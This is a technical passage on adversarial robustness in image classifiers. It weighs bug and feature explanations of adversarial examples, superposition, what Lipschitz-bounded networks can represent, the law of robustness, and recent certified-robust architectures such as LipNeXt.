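An independent check applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, which the networks had seen in training, to the adversarial examples. A feature that a network learned under such changes should survive them. Ordinary adversarial examples at ε = 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after these changes. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

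The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks whose score is below each threshold. The middle rows are for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small worst-case change to them.

| Training | ε (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
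| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

Against the ordinary network, bugs make up a large share of the successful attacks at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. The share depends on the threshold, which the data don't determine, and at 1/255 the share could be 23% or 64%. The paper suggests that the two kinds lie on a continuum.

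Nakkiran found a non-transferring perturbation for almost every image at 8/255, so bugs exist at that radius despite the near-zero share. The scores measure only what a standard attack finds, and a standard attack finds features when the radius is large enough. A defence that made every feature robust but left the bugs alone would therefore still fail against an attacker who looked for bugs.

Transfer is also an imperfect test of whether a feature predicts the label. If one network learned a useful pattern that the other four missed, the test would count an attack on that pattern as a bug. The method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn similar decision boundaries, and the paper concedes that this assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

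### Removing bugs without changing the features

Sharpness-aware training removed most of the bugs. At 1/255, the share of attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, and robust accuracy rose by almost 13 percentage points. On SVHN, at 3/255, the share scoring below 0.10 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. Earlier researchers had seen similar gains with no drop in clean accuracy and suggested that the method leads networks to learn more robust features.

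To test that suggestion, the researchers estimated how large a perturbation must be to reverse the features a network uses. They searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network while following the gradients of the other four networks, so that the search would use shared features. On CIFAR-10, the average size of this perturbation in ℓ2 was 0.38 after ordinary training, 0.38 after sharpness-aware training and 1.61 after adversarial training. So sharpness-aware training removed bugs but left the features as fragile as before, while adversarial training also made the features harder to reverse.

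The bugs also differ in shape. Around an ordinary picture, or an adversarial example that uses features, the loss changes gently in random directions. Around a bug it has a sharp minimum, so a small step in a random direction already undoes much of the attack. A confident wrong answer inside such a narrow pocket needs steep slopes around it, which a Lipschitz bound would forbid. (The paper connects bugs to sharpness but doesn't discuss Lipschitz bounds.)

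The same method helps explain results on the filtered pictures from which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features. In the replication, a network trained on such pictures had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.10, so most of them used features rather than bugs, which filtering does nothing to prevent. The researchers conclude that non-robust features come back because a network can rebuild them from pictures that look robust. This weakens editing the training pictures as a test of the feature view, because the edit doesn't fully remove non-robust features.

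### Superposition

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Each stored feature may be useful, but their directions overlap, so an attacker can activate the "dog" feature by activating features unrelated to dogs. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels the small interference between them. The attacker chooses a combination of features whose interference adds up to more than the bias cancels.

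Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Besides the toy experiments, they measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features in a long learned list. More superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack also raised the number of active features per image from about 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a single-step attack hardly changed it (128).

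Stevinson and colleagues used a synthetic task in which they could remove superposition. Each input holds evidence for several classes, the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network has to pass everything through a narrow layer. Because they knew the rule, they could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When the layer was narrower, attacks succeeded.

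They also offer an explanation for how attacks could transfer even if the attacked patterns don't predict the label. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between neighbouring classes made every network use nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. If this happens in real classifiers, transfer is weaker evidence of a predictive feature than the score above implies.

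The evidence from real classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and found that the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack on one class affected the others. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one per class. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. Removing the bottleneck at the output did not make them robust, so their vulnerability must also have another source, perhaps superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

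Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence that conflicts more directly with the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. If it did, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. They estimated the number of "effective" features in a layer from how evenly activity spreads over a sparse autoencoder's features. Adversarial training cut this number by up to 60% on ten-class problems but as much as doubled it on two-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. The increases were larger in wider networks.

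Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping features if it doesn't. This could reconcile their result with that of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had less spare capacity because it had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But the two groups used different proxies for superposition, and both proxies depend on how well the autoencoders work. Shi and colleagues judge that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

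### What a bound does to superposition

In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, superposition sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of their linear part. Each network multiplies 100 feature values by a weight matrix W with 20 rows, then by Wᵀ, then adds a bias and applies ReLU. Gorton and Lewis measure superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by 20. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of W's 20 squared singular values, so their measure is the average squared singular value. The Lipschitz constant of the linear part, WᵀW, is the largest squared singular value, which is at least the average. With three features per dimension, some change in the input therefore grows at least threefold before the bias and ReLU act on it.

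If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, features per dimension can't exceed 1, the point above which Gorton and Lewis count a network as using superposition. But the network still has 100 features and only 20 dimensions. Under the bound, the squared lengths of the 100 feature directions add up to at most 20, so on average the network recovers a feature at no more than a fifth of its original strength. It can drop 80 features or keep all 100 with weak signals. Keeping them all with the same overlaps only rescales the scores, which lowers the slope and the margin together and adds no robustness.

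This argument is an inference from their set-up, but it agrees with their conclusion that, if superposition is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network must give up some capacity to become robust. That need not reduce its accuracy, though. A wider layer has room for more perpendicular directions, so on this account more width might restore some of the accuracy a bounded network loses.

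### Which sensitivity is free to remove

None of these papers examines what the mixture of bugs and features means for Lipschitz bounds, so the following is inference. Bugs add nothing to clean accuracy, so removing them with a bound would not in itself reduce it. In Nakkiran's black and white pictures, a bound low enough to prevent the network from memorising the wrong labels would still let it tell white from black. However, a bound can't limit only the bugs, so it also limits the steep directions that carry a useful signal.

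The share of bugs among successful attacks doesn't measure how much of the accuracy loss better methods could avoid, because bugs account for none of that loss. The avoidable part depends on how many pictures an ordinary network labels correctly only because of features that a perturbation of size ε can reverse. The averages above give a rough idea of this. For CIFAR-10, reversing an ordinary network's features took an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.38 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and the usual certified radius is 0.14. If those figures are right, a network that kept the same features and had no bugs would resist most attacks at 0.14 without giving up much accuracy.

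The figures probably overstate the role of the features, because a search that follows other networks' slopes can miss shorter perturbations that fool the attacked network. In ℓ∞, the same search gave an average of 0.013, or about 3.3/255, but a direct attack at 3/255 fooled the ordinary network on nearly every picture. About 60% of those attacks scored above 0.10. No one has trained a network with the same features and no bugs. Sharpness-aware training came closest, but its robust accuracy at 3/255 was only 7.5%.

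At larger radii, less of the accuracy loss looks avoidable. A perturbation of 8/255 can reverse the features of almost any picture. The adversarially trained network's features took about four times as much perturbation to reverse as the ordinary network's, but its clean accuracy was 87.8%, against 94.1% for the ordinary network. The features may not account for all of that six-point gap, since adversarial training changes other things too. But if bugs explain much of the vulnerability at a radius of 0.14, a Lipschitz-bounded network certified at that radius should lose little accuracy, and a large loss there would suggest a problem with the layers or the training.

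## Which classifiers a Lipschitz-bounded network can represent

A Lipschitz-bounded network might lose accuracy because no network of its type can represent the classifier that the task needs. Researchers call this a limit on expressivity, the set of functions that a type of network can represent or approximate. The bound itself might rule out accurate classifiers, the layers used to enforce it might be unable to represent them, or representing them might take a far larger network than anyone trains. These possibilities have different implications for whether high sensitivity is the root cause of adversarial vulnerability.

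### Accuracy without margin

A Lipschitz bound rules out very few classifiers. Béthune and colleagues point out that every accurate network has a 1-Lipschitz copy with the same accuracy, because rescaling the scores changes no label. The bound restricts a network only when the output values themselves matter. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can match x² over a wide range.

They also prove a version that doesn't start from a trained network. For any boundary between two classes, however jagged, let the score f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. By the triangle inequality, f is 1-Lipschitz. With a single score for two classes, the certified radius is |f(x)|, which here is exactly the distance to the boundary. Other 1-Lipschitz scores with the same boundary can't give larger certificates. Brau and colleagues explain that a score that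 rises more slowly than the distance underestimates it.

Networks can come close to such functions in practice. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal outline. They trained another to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images whose labels they had assigned at random, so a 1-Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent a network from memorising its training data.

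Bounding the Lipschitz constant reduces the margin. On the picture where the original ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, its 1-Lipschitz copy has a margin of at most about 0.1. The copy's certified radius is therefore no larger than about 0.07, the distance at which the original failed.

On the known pictures, though, a large margin is possible in principle. Huster and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance from each CIFAR-10 picture to the nearest picture of another class, and for 95% of the pictures it was at least 4.58. A classifier based on distances, like the one Yang and colleagues used, could therefore certify those pictures up to a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the usual 36/255. Huster and colleagues add that their version of this classifier would probably do badly on new pictures.

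Another theorem in *Pay attention to your loss* indicates that the bound helps little with new pictures. Béthune and colleagues consider 1-Lipschitz classifiers that answer only when the absolute value of the score is at least m. They calculate the VC dimension of this set, which is the largest number of points its classifiers can label in every possible way. It is finite, so enough training examples guarantee good accuracy on new ones. But for inputs in a 3,072-dimensional unit cube and m = 36/255, their formula gives a VC dimension above 10²⁶⁰⁰, so the guarantee needs far too many examples to be useful with a training set of 50,000.

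These results remove one argument for the feature view, namely that accurate classifiers need a large Lipschitz constant. They do not affect its main claim, because that claim is about the margin a network can achieve on new images using the features it can learn.

### Why ReLU layers fall short

ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have norm at most 1 can't represent some 1-Lipschitz functions, such as the absolute value |x|.

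A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms can't represent |x| if its input weights w and output weights v each have Euclidean length at most 1. The hidden units with positive w are on when x is positive, and those with negative w are on when x is negative. A slope of 1 on the right requires the positive part of w and the matching part of v to each have length 1. A slope of −1 on the left requires the same of the negative part of w and its part of v. The whole of w has length at most 1, so it can't meet both requirements. If w and v are each split equally between the two sides, every part has length 1/√2 and the network computes |x|/2, which has half the slope the bound allows.

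*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved the general result for ℓ2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a product of factors, one for each layer. If every layer has norm at most 1, no layer can make up for a loss of gradient norm in another. A function whose gradient norm is exactly 1 almost everywhere therefore needs every layer to preserve that norm. A ReLU unit that is off has zero gradient, so every unit that affects the output has to be on, which makes the network linear. The theorem covers any activation that acts on one unit at a time and never decreases, including the sigmoid.

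For ℓ∞, Huster and colleagues measured the shortfall with a quantity they call intrinsic variability. It is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, for a total of 4. They proved that a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k, so |x| requires k to be at least 2 however many layers the network has. The shortfall increases with each bend. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten corners has an intrinsic variability of 22, so its layer-by-layer bound is at least 11 although its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

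Ordinary ReLU networks can easily learn |x|. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which computes exact Lipschitz constants for small networks, reports training unconstrained networks on |x| from 20 random starting points. Most of the ReLU networks had a true constant very close to 1, but the layer-by-layer bound overestimated it by almost 200% on average. Huster and colleagues found that bounding two layers together gives the correct value for |x|, although this bound too becomes loose for functions with more bends.

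Anil and colleagues saw a related effect on MNIST. They trained ReLU networks whose layers allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the largest slopes they observed at the training images were closer to 8. As they tightened the bound, more units stayed on for most images, and in the worst case about 10% were on for every image. Such units do no nonlinear processing, so the networks kept their slope by losing some of their nonlinearity.

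An accuracy gap measured on networks of this type is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity comes from the features. The bounded network can lose accuracy because its layers can't use the full slope the bound allows, even if the images contain plenty of robust information.

### Sorting the units

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that never shrinks the slope. It divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so a small change in the input keeps its length in the output. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, turns each pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)).

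A two-layer network with MaxMin activation can represent |x| exactly with weight vectors of Euclidean norm 1 in both layers. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin sorts these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer multiplies the first by 1/√2 and the second by −1/√2, then adds them to get |x|.

To compare activations on harder functions, they used pairs of probability distributions for which the best 1-Lipschitz function is a set of cones with slope 1. They trained networks on an objective whose maximum is exactly 1, so the value a network reaches indicates how much of the target it can represent.

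| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin (groups of two) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort (one group per layer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks reached about half of the optimum, and extra layers helped little when there were many inputs. MaxMin networks did much better but needed to be deep. Networks that sorted the whole layer solved the problem even with three layers, though Anil and colleagues found that they are often harder to train.

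They also proved that these networks are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning that for every such function on a bounded region and every error tolerance, some network stays within the tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. The proof requires the family of networks to contain a function through any two points that a slope of at most 1 can connect, and linear functions meet this requirement. The family must also contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, which it does because a network can run the two members side by side and sort their outputs.

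The theorem doesn't quite cover the networks people train. Running two networks side by side means stacking their weight matrices, and two stacked matrices of spectral norm 1 can have a joint spectral norm of √2. The proof avoids this by limiting the sum of the absolute weights into each unit after the first layer. Networks with spectral-norm limits or orthogonal matrices are easier to train. Anil and colleagues left open whether these are dense too, but reported finding no Lipschitz function that the networks failed to approximate in experiments.

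### Perturbations measured in ℓ∞

When the attacker is limited by the largest change to any one pixel, replacing ReLU with a better activation that acts on a single unit is not enough. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied "standard" Lipschitz networks, in which the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1 and each activation acts on a single unit.

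Suppose that each example has d coordinates, each 0 or 1. Any two different examples are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a classifier based on distances is 1-Lipschitz and can certify every example up to a radius of 1/2. Let the label be the logical OR of the coordinates, which is 1 if any coordinate is 1. The classifier's output must then change when any single coordinate changes from 0 to 1 while the others are 0. A network unit whose absolute weights add up to 1 can't be strongly sensitive to every coordinate, because with evenly spread weights, each coordinate changes its output by only 1/d.

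More layers don't help. Zhang and colleagues proved that for OR on d coordinates, and for every other non-constant rule that depends only on how many coordinates are 1, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies a radius above 1/(2d). The limit is 0.05 for ten coordinates and about 0.00016 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, far below the perturbation of 8/255 (0.031) that attackers are usually allowed. A dataset of about d examples is enough to bring the radius down to that order.

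The same obstacle appears with continuous inputs. The maximum of d numbers is a 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞, but Zhang and colleagues proved that, for inputs between 0 and 1, any standard Lipschitz network approximating it has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input. A network that always outputs 1/2 has a worst-case error of 1/2, so with 100 inputs, a standard network can reduce that error by at most 0.005.

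Anil and colleagues had attributed the failure of ReLU to the slope that it loses. An activation such as |x| loses no slope, so on that explanation it should solve the problem. In ℓ2 it does, since

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2,

and a network can compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, take the absolute value of the second, and add the two with weights of 1/√2. Every weight list has length 1. In ℓ∞, the weights into each unit may add up to 1 at most. The network can compute (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, but adding the first to the absolute value of the second takes two weights of 1, which add up to 2. The trouble in ℓ∞ is therefore in how the constraint lets a layer combine its inputs, and activations that compare several units avoid it.

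MaxMin networks can express the maximum, but only if they are deep. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for d inputs between 0 and 1, a MaxMin network with M layers has an error of at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d on some input. The MaxMin networks in earlier work had at most four layers, which gives an error of at least about 0.499 with 3,072 inputs. To represent every yes/no rule on d coordinates, the depth has to grow in proportion to d. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that the weights don't help, so the network amounts to a circuit of two-input logic gates. Most rules on d coordinates need on the order of 2^d/d gates, and a circuit with M layers has at most 2^(M+1) − 1.

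Zhang and colleagues then designed SortNet, in which each unit sorts all its inputs and then takes a weighted sum. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 it reached a certified robust accuracy of 93.4%, while a GroupSort network's was trivial. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.9% at 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255, better than every earlier method in their comparison that could be certified in a reasonable time. Since all these networks used the same kind of bound, part of the accuracy earlier networks had lost was due to their layers. Shallow MaxMin networks may also have been harder to train well, so the comparison doesn't separate what a network can represent from what training finds.

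### ReLU with residual connections

In ℓ2, ReLU turns out to be adequate if the architecture is different. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

with a spectral norm of W of at most 1 and τ between 0 and 2. Unlike an ordinary residual layer, this one can't double a change, because it subtracts the block's output instead of adding it, and the use of the same matrix on both sides makes the step a move downhill on a convex function. Earlier work had established that such steps are 1-Lipschitz.

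A single layer of this type can compute the absolute value. With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it outputs x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is x for positive x and −x for negative x. The impossibility theorem of Anil and colleagues doesn't apply, because the input also passes through the residual connection. The layer leaves x unchanged when the ReLU unit is off and reflects it when the unit is on, which preserves its length. With two inputs and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer sorts them, returning the maximum and then the minimum.

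Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers are dense in the single-output 1-Lipschitz functions on any closed and bounded region, if width and depth can grow. They also proved that the networks can exactly represent every piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function with finitely many pieces. The theorem doesn't separately limit the norm of the initial matrix, which maps the picture into the first hidden layer. People who build these networks limit that norm to 1, and the proof doesn't show that the networks are still dense under this limit.

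Another theorem covers an architecture that inserts constrained linear maps between the residual layers, so that every part has an explicit limit. For d inputs, it needs a width of only d + 3, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. Any function made of flat pieces is a maximum of several minimums of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input in d of its units and uses the other three to compute the pieces one at a time and store the running results. The depth grows with the number of pieces, and a curved function of thousands of inputs may need enormously many.

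These ℓ2 density results are all for networks with a single output. Anil and colleagues have a version for several outputs, but only in ℓ∞. Murari and colleagues extend theirs to several outputs, but the networks that approximate a 1-Lipschitz function need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves, so a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 wouldn't be valid.

The restriction to one output probably matters little for classification, because one could build a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each of the ten classes. A perturbation δ then changes each score by at most ‖δ‖₂ and the gap between two scores by at most 2‖δ‖₂, so the certified radius is M(x)/2. A network whose ten scores are jointly 1-Lipschitz would certify M(x)/√2. The single-output theorems therefore already guarantee robust classifiers whenever the classes are separated, though this construction needs ten networks instead of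 one and may reduce the certified radius by up to a factor of √2.

Density rules out one explanation for an accuracy gap in ℓ2, that the family of networks excludes the right function. It doesn't bound the size of the network needed to approximate that function.

### The law of robustness

One known cost in size comes from noisy labels. The conjecture that a network needs many parameters to fit its data smoothly concerned networks with two layers. Bubeck and Sellke proved a much more general version in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). If a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d coordinates each, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

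√(nd/p).

A constant of order 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, while merely fitting the examples takes only about n.

The law has three assumptions. First, the labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Second, the network's output depends reasonably smoothly on its parameters. Third, the inputs are isoperimetric, which means that any smooth function of a random input is rarely far from its average. If inputs are typically at a distance of about 1 from their average, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its own average by only about L/√d. Points spread evenly over a sphere are isoperimetric.

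The proof compares how unlikely a fit is with how many functions the network can choose from. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. Fix one function with constant L. Its values vary by only about L/√d, but the noise in the labels varies by an amount of order 1. The probability that this function happens to match the noise on n independent examples is about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p functions that differ noticeably from each other.
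3. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. With 10 million parameters, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about 3.9, assuming the images are scaled to a typical distance of 1 from their average. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a typical image is about 14 from the average, and the lower bound becomes 0.28. With a constant of 0.28, a score that has to reach +1 for one class and −1 for the other could still keep its boundary about 3.5 away from the images.

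So the law seems too weak to explain why ordinary networks fail at 36/255. By the same rough calculation, it would force the boundary to be within that distance only in networks with fewer than about 16,000 parameters, and image classifiers usually have hundreds of thousands or millions. Real photographs also violate the law's assumptions. CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise, and the strongest 16 components hold 72% of the variance, so a smooth function such as average brightness varies a lot between pictures. The dropped constants might change these numbers, but only a large change would alter the conclusion.

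The law does establish a source of steepness unrelated to fragile features. In Nakkiran's black and white pictures, fitting the wrong labels made the network steep, and the law describes how that steepness depends on the network's size. Where the law applies, a network that is too small has to be sensitive to fit noise, so limiting its slope would stop it from memorising the noise without losing anything useful. This fits the sensitivity view.

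### From the training set to new inputs

The law concerns fitting a training set. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) relates it to robust generalisation, which is whether a network that is robust on its training examples is also robust on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke had called this connection an open problem.

The starting point is a short calculation. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, which no classifier can predict, and measure error by the squared difference between score and label. If an L-Lipschitz network has an average squared error of R on the unperturbed training examples, an attacker with radius ε can raise that error to at most (√R + Lε)². On new examples, even without an attacker, the error is at least σ². The gap between robust error on new and on training examples is therefore at least

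σ² − (√R + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, a perfect fit (R = 0), L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the robust training error is at most 0.02 and the gap at least 0.23. A smaller L makes this guaranteed gap larger, because perturbing the training inputs then changes the network's memorised answers less, including the wrong ones, which keeps the robust training error low. If the labels contain no noise, the formula guarantees no gap.

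More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant without assuming isoperimetric inputs. Their bound is of order n^(1/d), the same order earlier researchers found for fitting alone. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so in high dimensions this bound hardly depends on the number of examples. For functions with small errors, their bound also depends on the perturbation radius.

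A network may need to be far larger to be robust on new inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, when two classes are well separated, a moderately large ReLU network can be robust on the training set. But for some such data, robustness on new inputs takes a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This holds even when a linear classifier can separate the classes, which makes ordinary accuracy easy. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the input space, the size needed is exponential in k instead.

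In the hypercube problem of Prach and Lampert, a learner had too few examples to find the robust rule. Here, no network of practical size could compute the robust rule even with unlimited examples. If the same is true of photographs, then the vulnerability of ordinary networks comes from neither faulty training nor a preference for fragile features, and a Lipschitz bound on a network of the same size would have to reduce either accuracy or margin. But the result is about the worst case, and human vision suggests that photographs are easier than that.

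### Larger networks in practice

The law of robustness suggests making networks larger, but it gives only the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for a given size. Training need not come near it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, argue that wider and deeper networks tend to be less smooth. They prove that, for a network with random Gaussian weights, the expected constant is at most a product with one factor per layer,

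(√(width of the layer before) + √(width of the layer)) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. With widths of 100 and σ = 0.1, each layer contributes a factor of 2, so ten layers give about 1,000. With widths of 400 and the same σ, each factor is 4, and ten layers give about a million.

Width raises the bound when σ is held fixed. If σ instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√width, as in common initialization schemes, each factor stays at 2 at any width, and only depth raises the bound. The formula gives only an upper bound, and it covers untrained networks.

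Huang and colleagues adversarially trained 125 versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, varying the number of layers in each of its three stages, and attacked them at ε = 8/255. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The standard version, with 46 million, had a robust accuracy of 51.4%. Another version, with 22 million, had more layers in the first two stages and far fewer in the last. It reached 54.0% with almost the same clean accuracy (86.8% against 87.1%). Narrowing only the last stage, which left 17 million parameters, gave a robust accuracy of 54.3%.

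The differences are small, and two runs of the standard version differed by 0.6 points. But removing layers from the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it, so the effect of extra parameters depended on where they were. Huang and colleagues explain this as a balance between the capacity that adversarial training needs and the sensitivity that extra layers add. If they are right, architecture affects sensitivity independently of the images, since all 125 networks were trained on the same ones. But a network with a smaller last stage might also combine patterns differently and so learn different features, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the sensitivity added by extra layers.

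## Why Lipschitz-bounded networks are less accurate

Lipschitz-bounded networks classify images less accurately than ordinary networks, although the gap has narrowed. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its 1-Lipschitz network with earlier ones, including Cayley (2021), named after the formula that keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, and LiResNet, a later and deeper network with residual connections. One row of the table includes images generated by a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training set.

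| Training data | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 21 million | 43.3% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
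| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Prach and Lampert's small ordinary network reaches 94% on CIFAR-10, so without generated images the gap in clean accuracy has shrunk from 19 points to 9. On ImageNet, LipNeXt is still 19 points below the 76.2% of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested. Newer ordinary networks do better than ResNet-50, a 2015 design, so the gap to the best of them is wider. Each bounded network's CRA is also 11 to 16 points below its clean accuracy, because it labels some pictures correctly but cannot certify them.

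Certifying a larger radius lowers accuracy further. For a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size with larger margins, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA. The feature view predicts a drop of this kind, because a larger ε rules out more features. But a perturbation of length 1 is still faint. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

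### How LipNeXt works

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were small partly because it is expensive to keep recomputing orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and updates it by

X ← X · exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. This makes exp(Δ) orthogonal, so the updated X stays orthogonal too. Because each training step is small, I + Δ + Δ²/2 is usually close enough to exp(Δ), and somewhat larger steps need one or two more terms. The small errors would add up over time, so after each pass through the data the algorithm replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

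LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter applied to one channel at a time preserves the length of every change only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. If a filter much smaller than the picture had two or more non-zero weights, it would fail on two pictures with one bright pixel each, spaced exactly as far apart as the filter's outermost non-zero weights. These pictures are perpendicular, but filtering would make them overlap, and a length-preserving map keeps perpendicular pictures perpendicular.

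A filter with one non-zero weight only shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered its CRA on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring parts of a picture. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, and replacing this with MaxMin lowered CRA by only half a point.

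The design is fast enough to test with much larger networks than before. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data, while an earlier network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes.

### The loss

A 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate on clean images. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture of 1-Lipschitz layers on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only a number t in the loss. With t = 0, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified robust accuracy (CRA). With t = 0.1, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA. No value of t gave good results on both.

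The loss divides the ten scores for a picture by their standard deviation plus t, subtracts 1 from the score of the correct class, and applies cross-entropy. With t = 0, the division removes the overall size of the scores, so a lead of 0.001 can count as much as a lead of 1, and the network can rely on arbitrarily faint patterns. With t = 0.1, scores that differ by much less than 0.1 differ very little after the division, so the network has to produce larger leads.

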